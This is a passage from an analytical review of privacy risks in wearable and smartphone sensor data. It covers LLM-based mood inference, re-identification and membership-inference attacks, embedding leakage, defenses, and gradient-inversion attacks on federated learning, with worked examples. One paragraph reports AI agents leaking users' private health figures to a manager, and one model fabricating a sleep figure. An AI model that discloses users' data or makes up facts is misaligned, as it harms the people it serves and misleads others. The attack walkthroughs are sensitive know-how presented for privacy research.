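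The system is an agent, a language model that can call software tools and choose its next step based on the results. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight tools. Some summarised the day or retrieved a particular signal, such as screen use in the past six hours. Others compared a reading with the person's own norm, or looked up similar days and similar people. If someone had walked very little, the agent could check whether that was unusual for them before making a prediction. It typically made six to 12 tool calls per prediction.

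The researchers compared this agent with a simpler system in which the same model received a fixed summary and answered once. They tested both on 4,112 survey entries, with and without the diary text the person had written at that moment. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| What the system predicts | Fixed summary, no current diary | Agent, no current diary | Agent with current diary |
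| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive mood above the person's norm | 0.502 | 0.595 | 0.720 |
| Negative mood above the person's norm | 0.510 | 0.591 | 0.716 |
| Wish to regulate emotion | 0.507 | 0.651 | 0.743 |
| Availability for support | 0.542 | 0.713 | 0.722 |

A score of 0.651 is moderate. Participants wished to regulate their emotions in 35% of the entries. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the agent without the diary would flag this wish correctly in about 23 of 100 entries and wrongly in 23. With the diary, it would flag the wish correctly in 26 and wrongly in 17.

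Even without the current diary, the agent's scores depended on more than sensor data. The agent could look up the person's answers from the previous two weeks, along with similar past days and what the person had reported on them. It also retrieved cases from 349 other participants, with their survey answers. After each entry, a short note was added to a running memory, based partly on whether the person had in fact wanted support and been available for it. Conventional models trained on the sensor data alone averaged 0.505 to 0.510 across the four targets, which is close to chance.

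Past answers may explain much of the result for availability. Some people nearly always say they are available and others rarely do, so an agent with access to their past answers can score well without detecting anything about the present moment. The version with the diary scored 0.722 for availability when the researchers pooled all entries, but its average within individual participants was only 0.603. Testing an agent that had only past answers would have shown how much the sensors added, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

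For similar reasons, the agent's lead over the fixed summary does not prove that investigating step by step is better. Both systems received examples from other people, but the agent could also see more detailed sensor data, comparisons with the person's norm and similar days from their past. Wang and colleagues did rule out the explanation that the agent simply made more calls to the model. When they ran the simpler system with the diary seven times per entry and took a majority vote, the agent's average lead shrank only from 0.131 to 0.126. Any of the other differences between the two systems could still explain the lead.

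### Weeks of data, but not raw data

Two other studies from the second half of 2026 gave language models longer records without training them on the task. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether students' depression or anxiety had improved, worsened or stayed the same between two dates at least 50 days apart. The model received two weeks of daily sensor values from before each date and the student's questionnaire answers from the first date. It assessed sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use in separate prompts, each with a summary of relevant research. It then combined the four assessments in another prompt and, in a last one, estimated how the student would answer the questionnaire on the second date.

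With three possible answers, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.33. The system scored 0.57 for depression on one dataset and 0.52 on another, and 0.43 and 0.47 for anxiety. A single plain prompt containing the same data scored 0.33 for depression on both datasets, no better than guessing, so the system's performance depended mostly on how the researchers organised the task. The best conventional models scored 0.46 and 0.44 for depression, but they had only 290 and 93 training examples. The second dataset had only 40 test cases, so the system's lead there could be due to chance.

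As in the South Korean cohort study, the first questionnaire may account for much of the system's performance. Ji and colleagues did not test the system without it, so the scores can't be attributed to the sensors alone.

*BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) found less reason for concern. It tested five models with four methods of handling the data, and compared the results with a program that ignored the sensors and always predicted the average score. Most combinations did worse than that program. The strongest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced the average error from 0.58 to 0.41 points for daily mood and from 0.48 to 0.45 for stress. For anxiety, its best error was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the program. These figures are the best of eight set-ups for each target, so they somewhat overstate the model's accuracy.

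More data did not reliably improve predictions. Several weeks of readings written out as text could exceed what a model accepts at once, and predictions got worse when Wu and colleagues put longer histories directly into the prompt. For anxiety, predictions from Fitbit summaries alone were often as good as or better than those that also used phone signals.

However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and both studies condensed the sensor data into daily values. No one seems to have published a test in which one of the strongest models of late 2026 could use tools to analyse weeks of raw signals. The weak results in BALMS are therefore little evidence of what such a model could do.

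### Words reveal more than movements

The results of PRIVA-SEE and PULSE are not directly comparable, because one system produced open-ended inferences and the other answered fixed questions. Still, both suggest that text is more revealing than data on movement and screen use. A single calendar entry can disclose a diagnosis, while weeks of movement and screen data, even combined with a person's past answers, supported only moderately accurate estimates of mood. Adding a few words of diary text raised the agent's balanced accuracy by 0.125 for both positive and negative mood, but by only 0.010 for availability.

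Someone worried about this kind of profiling would therefore probably protect their privacy more by refusing an app access to their calendar and photos than by switching off their step counter. A mental health app that already holds someone's sensor data and mood ratings could infer still more from their diary entries.

*SensorPersona* (2026) presents a system that continuously extracts a profile of the user from long streams of phone sensor data. *LogToPersona* (2026) aims to infer traits in eight categories, including financial behaviour and daily routine, from a single day's log of phone activity. Its 1,600 test cases are synthetic, so they can't show how accurate such profiles would be for real people. The model is meant to run on the phone, so the raw log would not have to be sent to a server, but an app that sent the finished profile to its maker would still reveal the traits.

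A person's own AI assistant can also pass on private data. *AskWearables* (2026) tested agents that wrote messages to a user's manager while they had access to the user's wearable data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for most of the leaks of private figures, while each of the three frontier models leaked in at most one of 20 runs under any condition. When a software gate withheld the private figures from the agents, only one of 300 runs counted as a leak. In that run, the model wrote that the user had slept "about 5 hours", a figure it had made up.

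## Attack experiments on data with the names removed

Unlike a company that profiles the users of its own app, a data buyer usually has to work out whose data it holds. To test how easily a buyer could do this, researchers take recordings of known people, hide the names, and try to match each one to a separate, named recording of the same person. Success rates range from under 1% to 100%. Much of the difference comes from what else the attacker knows and how much time separates the two recordings.

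### Finding a person from 16 seconds of data

*Slice it up* (Lange, Christen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs only a short recording of a named person. The attacker might get it from a workout posted on a fitness app, a leaked cloud account or an intercepted Bluetooth connection. The attack measures how similar two recordings are, whereas many earlier attacks had to train a model on labelled data first.

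The measure is dynamic time warping (DTW), which compares two series of readings while allowing either one to stretch. Stretching helps because a heartbeat or an arm movement never takes exactly the same time twice. For a known sample *A* and an equally long slice *S* of an unnamed record, the distance is:

DTW(*A*, *S*) = the minimum, over all pairings *φ*, of Σ |*aᵢ* − *sⱼ*| for the pairs (*i*, *j*) in *φ*

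A pairing must start with the two first readings, end with the two last and keep the order in between, but it may pair one reading with several neighbours. The attack, called Slicing-DTW, cuts each person's record *T* into slices as long as the sample, with each slice overlapping the one before by half. It then keeps the distance to the nearest slice:

*D*(*A*, *T*) = the minimum, over all slices *Tₖ*, of DTW(*A*, *Tₖ*)

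Suppose the known sample is (1, 4, 2, 2) and person X's record is (3, 3, 1, 1, 5, 2, 2, 3). The table compares the sample with X's three slices and with the best slice from person Y.

| Slice | Point-by-point distance | DTW distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X, readings 1–4: (3, 3, 1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| X, readings 3–6: (1, 1, 5, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| X, readings 5–8: (5, 2, 2, 3) | 7 | 6 |
| Y, best slice: (2, 3, 3, 2) | 3 | 3 |

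X's middle slice has the same shape as the sample, but its peak comes one step later. DTW pairs the sample's 1 with both of X's 1s, its 4 with X's 5, and both of its 2s with X's final 2. Only the 4 and 5 differ, so X's distance is 1. Y's distance is 3, so X ranks first. Without warping, Y would have ranked first. The attack repeats the calculation for pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement, averages the four distances for each person, and ranks everyone in the dataset by the average.

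Lange and colleagues tested the attack on WESAD, a public dataset often used to develop stress detectors. The data come from a laboratory study in which 12 men and three women wore sensors on the wrist and chest. They spent 20 minutes in a neutral state, watched funny clips, took a standard social stress test and did a guided breathing exercise. The attack used only the wristband data, about 36 minutes per person.

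The attack ranked the right person first for all 15 participants, using a 16-second sample. It also made no errors among 10,000 synthetic people, but it needed about nine minutes of data. Searching this larger group for one person took 122 seconds on a single processor core.

### The person or the session

These results are less alarming than they look, because each sample came from the same laboratory session as the record it had to match. Lange and colleagues took the sample from the middle of a stretch of the recording and discarded about 16 seconds on either side. The person was still in the same room with the same strap on the same wrist, so the attack may have matched the session rather than the person. Skin temperature alone gave a success rate of 99.6%. It changes slowly within a session, but it also depends on the room and on clothing, so it probably wouldn't identify someone reliably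 a month later.

Warping did not contribute to the 16-second result either. The attack condenses each segment of roughly 16 seconds into one value, so a 16-second sample has only one value per sensor, which warping cannot stretch.

Another reason for caution is that parts of the WESAD samples may have been left in the records by mistake. In a further test, the attack could report that a person was not in the dataset if the nearest record was too far from the sample. On WESAD, this worked best with the cutoff set at zero, so the correct records must have been at distance zero from the samples, at least after rounding. Two separate stretches of someone's pulse and movement would hardly ever match so exactly.

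Tests on the synthetic crowd can't establish how well the attack would work among 10,000 real people, because a generator trained on WESAD's 15 participants produced the whole crowd. Lange and colleagues argue that their estimate is conservative because the synthetic people resemble one another more closely than the real ones do. That is a fair point, but data from 15 people can't capture the variety among 10,000. Three other versions of the attack did no better than guessing in this crowd.

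The experiment shows that someone with one piece of a recording can find the rest of it. If a runner posts 20 minutes of sensor data from a workout, a data buyer who holds the whole day's recording without a name could match the two in the same way.

### Matching across days

The WristPrint study is stronger evidence about ordinary life. Its 353 participants wore wrist sensors for an average of about 540 hours each, and the sensors recorded roughly 75 numbers a second. The attacker needs a named recording of the target's raw movements and a neural network trained on other people's data. The network predicts whether short segments of the named and unnamed recordings come from the same person, and the attack combines these predictions into one score. Nebeker and colleagues cite the 96% figure from this experiment for one day of accelerometer data. Kumar, one of those colleagues, also worked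 on WristPrint. They add that the risk isn't limited to walking, since the study also covered exercise and sitting still.

Most companies share data much coarser than raw movement readings. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested summaries of activity from 14,451 Americans who had worn a motion sensor on the hip for a week. In the paper's scenario, an employer has its employees' names, demographic data and activity data from a wellness programme. A healthcare provider gives the employer medical records that contain the same kinds of demographic and activity data but no names. If the employer can match the two sets, it learns which employees have which illnesses.

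The researchers trained a model on data from Monday to Wednesday and tested whether it could recognise the same people in data from Thursday and Friday. It matched about 95% of adults. The table gives the results for the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 survey.

| What the attacker can compare | Adults matched |
| --- | --- |
| Daily activity totals only | 0.2% |
| Activity in 20-minute blocks only | 5.9% |
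| Age, sex and 20-minute activity | 32% |
| Six demographic facts only | 81% |
| Six demographic facts and daily totals | 87% |
| Six demographic facts and 20-minute activity | 95% |

The matching depended mostly on the six facts, which were age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth. Only a few adults in the survey shared any given combination, so the activity data was needed only to tell those few apart. Activity data alone correctly matched about 280 of the 4,720 adults (6%), compared with the one match expected from guessing.

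Removing income, education, ethnicity and country of birth cut the success rate from 95% to 32%, while reducing a day's activity to a single total cut it only to 87%. Na and colleagues recommend combining the data of many people, because coarser timing protects so little when the demographic facts remain. However, their data are old, and a modern watch records much more than hip movement, so 5.9% is a poor guide to what someone could do with the watch's full record.

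### Strangers in the crowd

The shape of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical signal, varies from person to person. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who has named ECGs from a leak or a telehealth service and wants to find the same people in a public dataset. They trained a neural network on recordings from five public collections. The paper reports a total of 109 people, although the collections it lists add up to 106. The network matches each new recording to the most likely person, or labels it "unknown" if its confidence is too low.

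The paper's headline accuracy is 85%, but accuracy was 74% in the scenario it describes as realistic, where the attacker doesn't know which people appear in the target data. A real attack may be less accurate still, because the attacker's recordings and the target recordings in the experiment came from the same collections. Those collections differ in equipment and in their patients' illnesses, so the network could narrow down the candidates by recognising which collection a recording came from.

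The error rates matter more than the accuracy. At the best confidence threshold, the attack wrongly matched 15.6% of strangers to someone in the attacker's named records and failed to recognise 12.8% of the people who were in them. Suppose an attacker has named ECGs from 100 people and searches 10,000 unnamed records, 100 of which belong to them. At these rates, the attack would recognise about 87 of the 100 but would also wrongly name about 1,540 strangers. Only about one match in 19 would belong to someone the attacker was looking for.

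Success rates from small groups therefore don't carry over to large ones. Na and colleagues found that their match rate was still 90.5% when a quarter of the people in the test data were missing from the training data, but they expect it to fall substantially as that share grows. An attacker who knows that the target is in a study of 50 people has a much better chance of identifying them than one who searches a company's entire customer base.

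The larger gap in this evidence is the effect of time. The two recordings were seconds or minutes apart in the WESAD test and days apart in the national survey, and the ECG study did not test the effect of time. Over a year, people change jobs, injure a knee, start taking medication that slows the heart or buy a different watch. All of these changes would make matching harder, but experiments like these cannot show by how much.

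### What an embedding still contains

Embeddings, which are lists of numbers, look safer to share than recordings because nobody can read them as a heartbeat or a brain wave. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) audited the embeddings from three models of the EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded from the scalp.

Tai trained decoders to estimate, from an embedding alone, how strong the brain's rhythms were at different frequencies, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. As a control, Tai fed the decoders random or shuffled embeddings. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.28 to 0.45 higher with real embeddings than with the controls.

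These rhythms contain some information about what a person is doing. In one sleep dataset, an attacker could tell sleep from waking with a balanced accuracy of 0.91. For distinguishing five sleep stages, balanced accuracy was 0.51, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Each test group had only five people, but the result held across repeated splits. A decoder trained on one model's embeddings also worked on the other two models' embeddings after a simple conversion. An attacker can work out the conversion between two models by running the same recordings through both.

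Identifying people was harder. An attacker who already had labelled embeddings from all 20 people in a group could match one model's embeddings to the right person 95% of the time. The rates for the other two models were 76% and 47%. In the sleep dataset, which had 13 people and only two EEG channels, the rate fell to 20%, compared with 8% for guessing. In one run, the rate dropped from 92% to 82% when Tai left a time gap between the known and new recordings. These attacks require labelled data from the target.

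The audit found no evidence for the worst possibility, that someone could rebuild the original brain waves from an embedding. This is only mildly reassuring, because Tai mainly checked whether the data contained near-copies and did not try hard to reconstruct the brain waves.

### Logins that reveal gender

Some banks and phone makers verify users by how they speak, type, walk or move their eyes. The software turns each sample into an embedding and compares it with the owner's stored one. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) tested what else these embeddings reveal, using 11 models and nine datasets. The attacker in the study has access to the login model and to samples labelled with gender, uses them to learn to infer gender from embeddings, and then does so for people who aren't in the labelled samples.

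| Behaviour | Accuracy for gender |
| --- | --- |
| Voice | 86–95% |
| Eye movements | 57–78% |
| Typing and touch | 61–69% |
| Walking | 50–70% |

Khan and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, but that baseline is too low for datasets with more men than women. In the typing dataset with the highest score, 69%, always answering "male" would be right about 61% of the time. In one eye-movement dataset, the same strategy would be right 57% of the time, which equals the weaker model's result. Khan and colleagues also report the best of several classifiers, which makes the attacks look still more successful. Gender leaks clearly from voice data, where most listeners could guess it anyway, and modestly from typing data.

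Wearables can reveal a person's sex, despite the low figures for walking. Apple's model, which had pulse data and was not designed for logins, identified it almost every time. Accuracy also ranged from 50% to 70% among the walking models on one dataset, so a model's design can matter as much as the signal.

### Who was in the training data

Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested membership inference against models trained with five public ECG datasets. In their strongest attack, the attacker measures how close the target's embedding is to those of some people known to be in the training data. On two small datasets, the attack reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0 against models trained to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same recording. On the largest dataset, AUROC was between 0.52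 and 0.69, depending on the model. At a threshold that should wrongly flag only 1% of non-participants, the attack correctly identified between 6% and 28% of participants.

The perfect scores probably reflect differences between the datasets more than differences between the people in them. All the outsiders in the test came from other datasets, with different patients and often different equipment. One of the two small datasets contains recordings from a mobile device at 1,000 readings a second, while another collection used 128. Wang and colleagues converted everything to the same rate, but traces of the original equipment can remain after conversion. An attack could therefore succeed by detecting which device or hospital the data came from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that revealing which institution contributed data is itself a privacy breach.

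That may be so, but it is a different breach. To show that a model reveals whether a particular person's data was used to train it, the outsiders would have to be patients from the same clinic, recorded on the same machines, whose data the researchers had left out of training. Tai's audit of EEG embeddings also included a membership test, which gave AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.70. These weak results fit the argument in the critical review of membership inference that such attacks are a serious threat only under strict conditions. Small medical studies come closest to meeting those conditions, since they have few participants and often cover a single diagnosis.

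### Replacing places with categories

If removing names is not enough, the data holder can alter the data before releasing them. *From Coordinates to Context* replaces each GPS position with a kind of place. A map server run by the researchers looks up the coordinates and returns one of 103 types, such as "dormitory". A fixed table, drafted with the help of a language model, then assigns each type to a broad category such as home, school, work or recreation. The released data can show that someone spent three hours at home without showing where the home is.

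The paper reports that an attacker's first guess at a person's identity was then right 15% of the time. It gives a figure of over 96% for data with the detailed place types, but that comes from a separate collection of GPS traces called GeoLife. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the paper puts the improvement on GeoLife at only two to three times. The 15% is still well above chance for a group the size of StudentLife, where a random guess among 48 students would be right 2% of the time.

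The private version recognised stress slightly less well than the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 1,131 daily stress reports from a few dozen students, though, a modest loss could easily go undetected. The method protects people only from those who receive the released data. The map server still receives every coordinate, so an insider with access to it can see them all.

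### Separating private traits from movement

Android lets any app read the motion sensors more than 200 times a second without asking the user. *Protecting Activity Sensing Data Privacy Using Hierarchical Information Dissociation* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents Hippo, a filter that would sit between the sensors and the apps. Hippo adds noise to the motion data, then removes the noise with a trained diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. The reconstruction keeps the broad pattern of the activity but loses small individual details. Unlike most earlier filters, Hippo can be trained without labels such as age or gender.

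A user can also choose how much detail an app receives. A fall detector needs data showing that someone was walking and then hit the floor, but not the hand movements that could reveal a typed password. At the coarser settings, Hippo generates data that show activities like walking and falling but leave out those hand movements.

At the finest setting, attackers could infer private traits correctly only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing for a trait with two values, while apps recognised activities as well as before. This is an excellent result, but it applies only to the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried. The activities themselves can also reveal private traits. StepFM could pick out people with diabetes from step counts alone, so a filter that keeps step counts accurate for a fitness app will keep that information too.

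Khan and colleagues found that removing a trait from an embedding can work very well or fail completely. One method trains a network to rebuild the embedding in a form meant to hide gender. For a voice model, it cut the accuracy of gender inference from 86% to 52% and raised the login system's error rate only from 0.90% to 0.97%. For one typing model, the same method slightly increased the accuracy of gender inference, from 63% to 65%, and raised the error rate from 8% to 12%. Another method, which deletes the parts of the embedding most closely related to gender, raised a different typing model's error rate from 12% to 45%. That makes the login nearly useless, since guessing gives 50%.

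These outcomes depended on whether the model stored gender separately from the features it used to recognise people. The amount of leakage at the start did not predict the outcomes, since voice leaked the most but was the easiest to clean.

### Adding plain noise

The simplest countermeasure is to add a random number to every reading. Lange and colleagues did this to the WESAD records, using noise from a Laplace distribution, which produces mostly small values and a few large ones. They added no noise to the attacker's sample. The table shows the results of their best attack when it used all the sensors equally and when the attacker knew which sensors worked best. The F1 score measures stress detection by combining the share of stressed moments found with the share of alarms that are correct.

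| Noise scale (readings run from 0 to 1) | Stress detection, F1 | Attack success, all sensors | Attack success, best sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.88 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 25% | 42% |
| 15 | About 0.3, no better than guessing | 12% | 16% |

Guessing would find the right person 7% of the time, and the attack still did slightly better than that when the noise had ruined the data completely. The middle row is a compromise, but a poor one for the participants, because the stress detector loses a fifth of its score and a well-informed attacker still finds two people in five.

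Adding noise to embeddings had a similar weakness in Tai's audit. At the highest noise level tested, an attacker could identify 26% of people from one model's embeddings, down from a higher share without noise. But the balanced accuracy for telling sleep from waking fell only from 0.91 to 0.80, and an attacker who knew the noise level and adjusted for it reached 0.82. Shrinking the embeddings to 16 numbers reduced identification even less, and an attacker could still identify 77% of people.

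These experiments measure how well particular attacks work on noisy data, and other attacks may work better. One obvious method is to average many readings. If the noise on each reading is independent, averaging 1,000 readings reduces the noise by a factor of about 32, while leaving a slowly changing signal such as skin temperature almost unchanged.

Differential privacy often uses the same Laplace noise, but it sets the amount by how much one person's data could change the whole release. Noise of scale 2 on a reading between 0 and 1 gives that reading a privacy budget of 0.5, which is a fairly strong guarantee. But under the simplest accounting, the budgets of separate readings add up. At WESAD's 64 pulse readings a second, the total reaches 1,920 after one minute, which guarantees practically nothing. To protect a whole person this way, the data holder would have to add far more noise or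 release far fewer numbers.

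## Federated learning: what it keeps on the device and what leaks

Adding noise and replacing places with categories protect recordings already collected. Federated learning removes the need to collect recordings in one place, because each participant, called a client, sends a server only updates to a shared model. But the updates depend on the client's recordings, and researchers have used updates to infer people's traits and sometimes to recover exact readings.

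### How federated averaging works

The usual method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. The server sends every client the same starting model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each client adjusts the weights to fit its own data and sends the adjusted list back. The server averages the lists, giving more influence to clients with more data, and sends out the result as the starting model for the next round:

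*w* = Σₖ (*nₖ* / *n*) *wₖ*

Here *wₖ* is the list of weights from client *k*, *nₖ* is the number of records that client has, *n* is the total number of records, and *w* is the new shared model.

Suppose two phones train a model that estimates low mood, and one of its weights sets how strongly time at home raises the estimate. The weight starts at 0.2. The first phone has 300 records from someone who stays in when they feel miserable, and training raises the weight to 0.6. The second has 100 records from someone who is happiest at home, and training lowers it to −0.2. The server averages the two weights in proportion to the number of records: (300/400) × 0.6 + (100/400) × (−0.2) = 0.4. The new model reflects how both owners behave, even though neither phone has sent a location.

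The new weight is worse for the second owner than the old one, because it treats evenings at home as an even stronger sign of low mood. Personalised variants of federated learning address this problem. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) describes two well-known ones. In FedPer, clients share the layers that turn sensor features into an embedding, but each client keeps its own final layer, which turns the embedding into a prediction. The second phone could then treat time at home as a good sign without affecting the first. In pFedMe, each client has its own complete model, and a penalty during training keeps it close to the shared one.

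### How an update can reveal a reading

To adjust the model's weights, a client calculates a gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. In FedSGD, the simplest form of federated learning, the client calculates one gradient per round and sends it to the server.

Take a reading with a pulse of 72 and a movement level of 0.4. A unit in the model's first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant called the bias:

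*z* = *w*₁ × 72 + *w*₂ × 0.4 + *b*

Training then works out how strongly the model's error depends on *z*. Suppose this error signal is 0.5. The gradient for each weight is the error signal times the input that the weight multiplies. The bias has no input, so its gradient is just the error signal:

- weight gradients: 0.5 × (72, 0.4) = (36, 0.2)
- bias gradient: 0.5

The server receives 36, 0.2 and 0.5. It divides the first two numbers by the third, the error signal, and gets the exact reading, (72, 0.4). This works for any number of inputs as long as the error signal isn't zero.

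However, clients usually average the gradients over a batch of readings, so the division gives a mixture of them. Suppose the batch also contains a reading of (90, 0.1) with an error signal of 0.1. The averaged gradients are (22.5, 0.105) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias, so the server gets (75, 0.35), which matches neither reading. If the second error signal were −0.4 instead, the server would get a pulse of 0.

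Batches don't always prevent exact recovery, because a layer has many units and each one mixes the readings differently. In many networks, a reading affects a unit's gradients only if it activates the unit, meaning that the unit's output is positive. If only one reading in the batch activates a unit, that unit's gradients reveal the reading exactly. This becomes rarer in larger batches. In *Cutting Through Privacy*, Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) proved for several kinds of random data that attacks that isolate readings this way recover a share of the batch that shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, provided the number of inputs stays the same.

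Several local training steps make recovery harder still if they use different readings, because the server sees only the total change. If a phone took ten ordinary training steps on the same single reading, the error signals would add up equally in the weights and the bias, and dividing the weight change by the bias change would still recover the reading. The model also changes between steps, so a unit that responded to a reading at the first step may not respond to it at the fifth.

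### Servers that watch and servers that cheat

An "honest-but-curious" server runs the training correctly but studies the updates it receives. According to Diana and colleagues, the best exact attack of this kind recovers batches of up to about 25 records. Another attack, which accepts approximate answers, reconstructed about 70% of a batch of 128 rows of tabular data.

In many of these attacks, the attacker makes up a recording, calculates the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the recording until that gradient matches the one the device sent. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to models that forecast time series such as household electricity use. The attack uses data from a similar source and exploits the trends and repeating patterns in consumption. On most types of model, its reconstruction error was between a tenth and a half of that of earlier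 attacks.

Recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time, were harder to attack because many different series can leave such a network in the same internal state. Meijer and colleagues did not test body signals, but a similar attack on heart recordings seems plausible because a pulse also repeats.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites later attacks that handle large batches, combine leaks from several rounds, or recover text from language model updates. Text recovery matters for systems such as *FedTherapist* (2023), which monitors mental health by training on what people say and type on their phones.

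A dishonest server can do much more, because it chooses the model that clients train. In Diana and colleagues' attack, the server sends weights that make each unit respond only to readings on one side of a boundary. It moves the boundary slightly each round and compares the updates. If they differ, at least one reading lies between the old and new positions. The server then narrows that gap until it contains a single reading, and subtracts one update from the other to isolate that reading's contribution.

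In the example above, suppose the unit at first responds only to the reading (72, 0.4). The averaged gradients are (18, 0.1) and 0.25. After the boundary moves, the unit responds to both readings, and the gradients become (22.5, 0.105) and 0.3. The differences are (4.5, 0.005) and 0.05, and dividing the first by the second gives (90, 0.1), the second reading.

Diana and colleagues tested the attack on data from 30 people who carried a phone at the waist during activities such as walking and sitting. Each record contained 561 features. The simulated client had 4,096 records and sent one gradient per round, averaged over all of them. With 1,000 units in the model's first layer, the server recovered 71% of the records after ten rounds and 99.98% after 50. An earlier attack by a malicious server recovered about 2% in 50 rounds.

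The test conditions made the attack easier. The client used the same data in every round, took only one training step per round, and accepted whatever model it received. Diana and colleagues say that clients which update the model over several small batches remain an open problem for the attack. The rigged models are nearly useless for recognising activities, so a client that checked them would probably notice. But ordinary phone owners can't check the models themselves, and the app that could usually comes from the same company as the server. Secure aggregation, which shows a server only the sum of many clients' updates, would not stop the attack, although the server might not know whose readings it had recovered.

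### Inferring a speaker's sex

An attacker may be able to learn private information about a user without the readings. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) tested whether updates from an emotion model reveal the speaker's sex, though the model was trained only to classify speech as neutral, happy, sad or angry.

The attacker in the study sees updates but no speech. The attacker first runs separate federated training on public recordings of other people, whose sex is known, and uses the resulting updates to train a second model to tell men's updates from women's. The attacker then applies this model to the target's updates. Feng and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of acted speech, treating each in turn as the private data and the other two as public. The attack was right between 70% and 97%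 of the time, depending on the data, the speech features and the training method.

Most of the information was in the first layer, as the table shows. The ranges cover six kinds of speech features on all three collections.

| Part of the update | FedSGD, one gradient | FedAvg, one pass in small batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First layer | 73–97% | 70–94% |
| Second layer | 60–81% | 52–61% |
| Third layer | 55–65% | 50–59% |

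Personalised methods such as FedPer keep the last layer private but share the early ones, which is a problem because the first layer leaks information. Averaging over several steps reduced this leak only slightly.

The highest figures come from two collections with only ten and 12 speakers, where Feng and colleagues split each speaker's data among ten simulated clients. In the third collection, which had 91 speakers with one client each, the attack succeeded 70–87% of the time. But the updates revealed the speaker's sex even after Feng and colleagues had rescaled each person's speech features to that person's own average and spread, which should have removed simple differences such as a lower voice.

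The same method could target age or a diagnosis if the attacker had suitable examples. No one has shown how well that would work on mood models trained on phone or watch data.

In a follow-up, *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022) had each client add noise to its update. When the attacker saw only one update, moderate noise cut its balanced accuracy in inferring sex from 78–93% to 51–59%, close to guessing, and lowered the emotion model's score by at most about three percentage points. With less noise and access to every update from a client, the attacker got back to 82% in one test. A real server sees every update unless something else hides them. The formal guarantee was also extremely weak, since its settings allowed it to fail with a probability of one half, so a better attack might succeed even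 where this one failed. *FedEmoNet* (2026), which presents a system for recognising emotion in speech, criticises current federated emotion research for lacking formal privacy guarantees.

### When the client is a country

How much an update reveals about one person depends on whose data the client holds. Kalpande and colleagues tested a design in which each client held one country's data. They used DiversityOne, a dataset in which students in eight countries rated their mood about every half hour for four weeks while an app recorded phone sensor data. They excluded two countries because of missing or corrupted data, which left about 54,700 ratings from 167 participants in Britain, China, Denmark, India, Mexico and Paraguay. The model had to predict whether each rating was positive, neutral or negative from the surrounding ten minutes of sensor data.

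Kalpande and colleagues call their method FedFAP. Each country sends the server a list of the features it has. One part of the model uses only the features that every country has, and the countries train this part together. A second part uses a country's remaining features, and a third combines the first two. The second and third parts never leave the country. A country with good Bluetooth data can therefore use it even if another country has none.

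The table gives the average AUROC on people who were not in the training data.

| Method | Rounds | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pFedMe | 20 | 0.491 |
| FedPer | 20 | 0.518 |
| FedFAP, simple network | 20 | 0.627 |
| FedFAP, best network | 20 | 0.684 |
| FedFAP, best network | 50 | 0.744 |

The paper's main result is 0.744, but the paper reports no results for the other federated methods beyond 20 rounds. Those methods also used much smaller networks and only the features that all countries shared.

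The comparison with centralised training has a similar problem, because the models trained on everyone's pooled data received only the shared features. FedFAP scored roughly 0.78 to 0.88 in India, Mexico, Paraguay and Britain, where the centralised models mostly stayed below 0.55. In Denmark, it scored about 0.65 against 0.60. FedFAP's lead may come from the extra features or from fitting each country separately, and there is no reason to think that leaving the data in place made the model more accurate. The study did not include a model that each country trained alone on all its features, so it does not show how much the cooperation added.

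In China, FedFAP scored about 0.52, while the best centralised models reached 0.61 to 0.62. Kalpande and colleagues attribute this to the loss of 17 Chinese features that had too many missing values. That can't be the whole explanation, because FedFAP still had every feature that the centralised models used. Other researchers should also reproduce the scores above 0.8 elsewhere before anyone relies on them, because models in the EmoPhone study averaged below 0.6 for new people even though they had far more sensor data per rating.

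The design prevents the transfer of raw data abroad, but someone in each country still holds all the raw data from that country's participants, including their average latitude and longitude in each ten-minute window. An insider or a thief there would find a smaller version of the database that a centralised study would hold.

In other systems, each phone is a client. FedTherapist works this way, and *Privacy preserving loneliness detection* tested federated learning on single users' sensor data. The raw data stay on the phone, as most people would expect if promised that their data never leave the device. But each update then describes only one person, so anything an attacker infers from it is about that person. Individuals are harder to pick out from a country's update, which averages over thousands of records from dozens of people.

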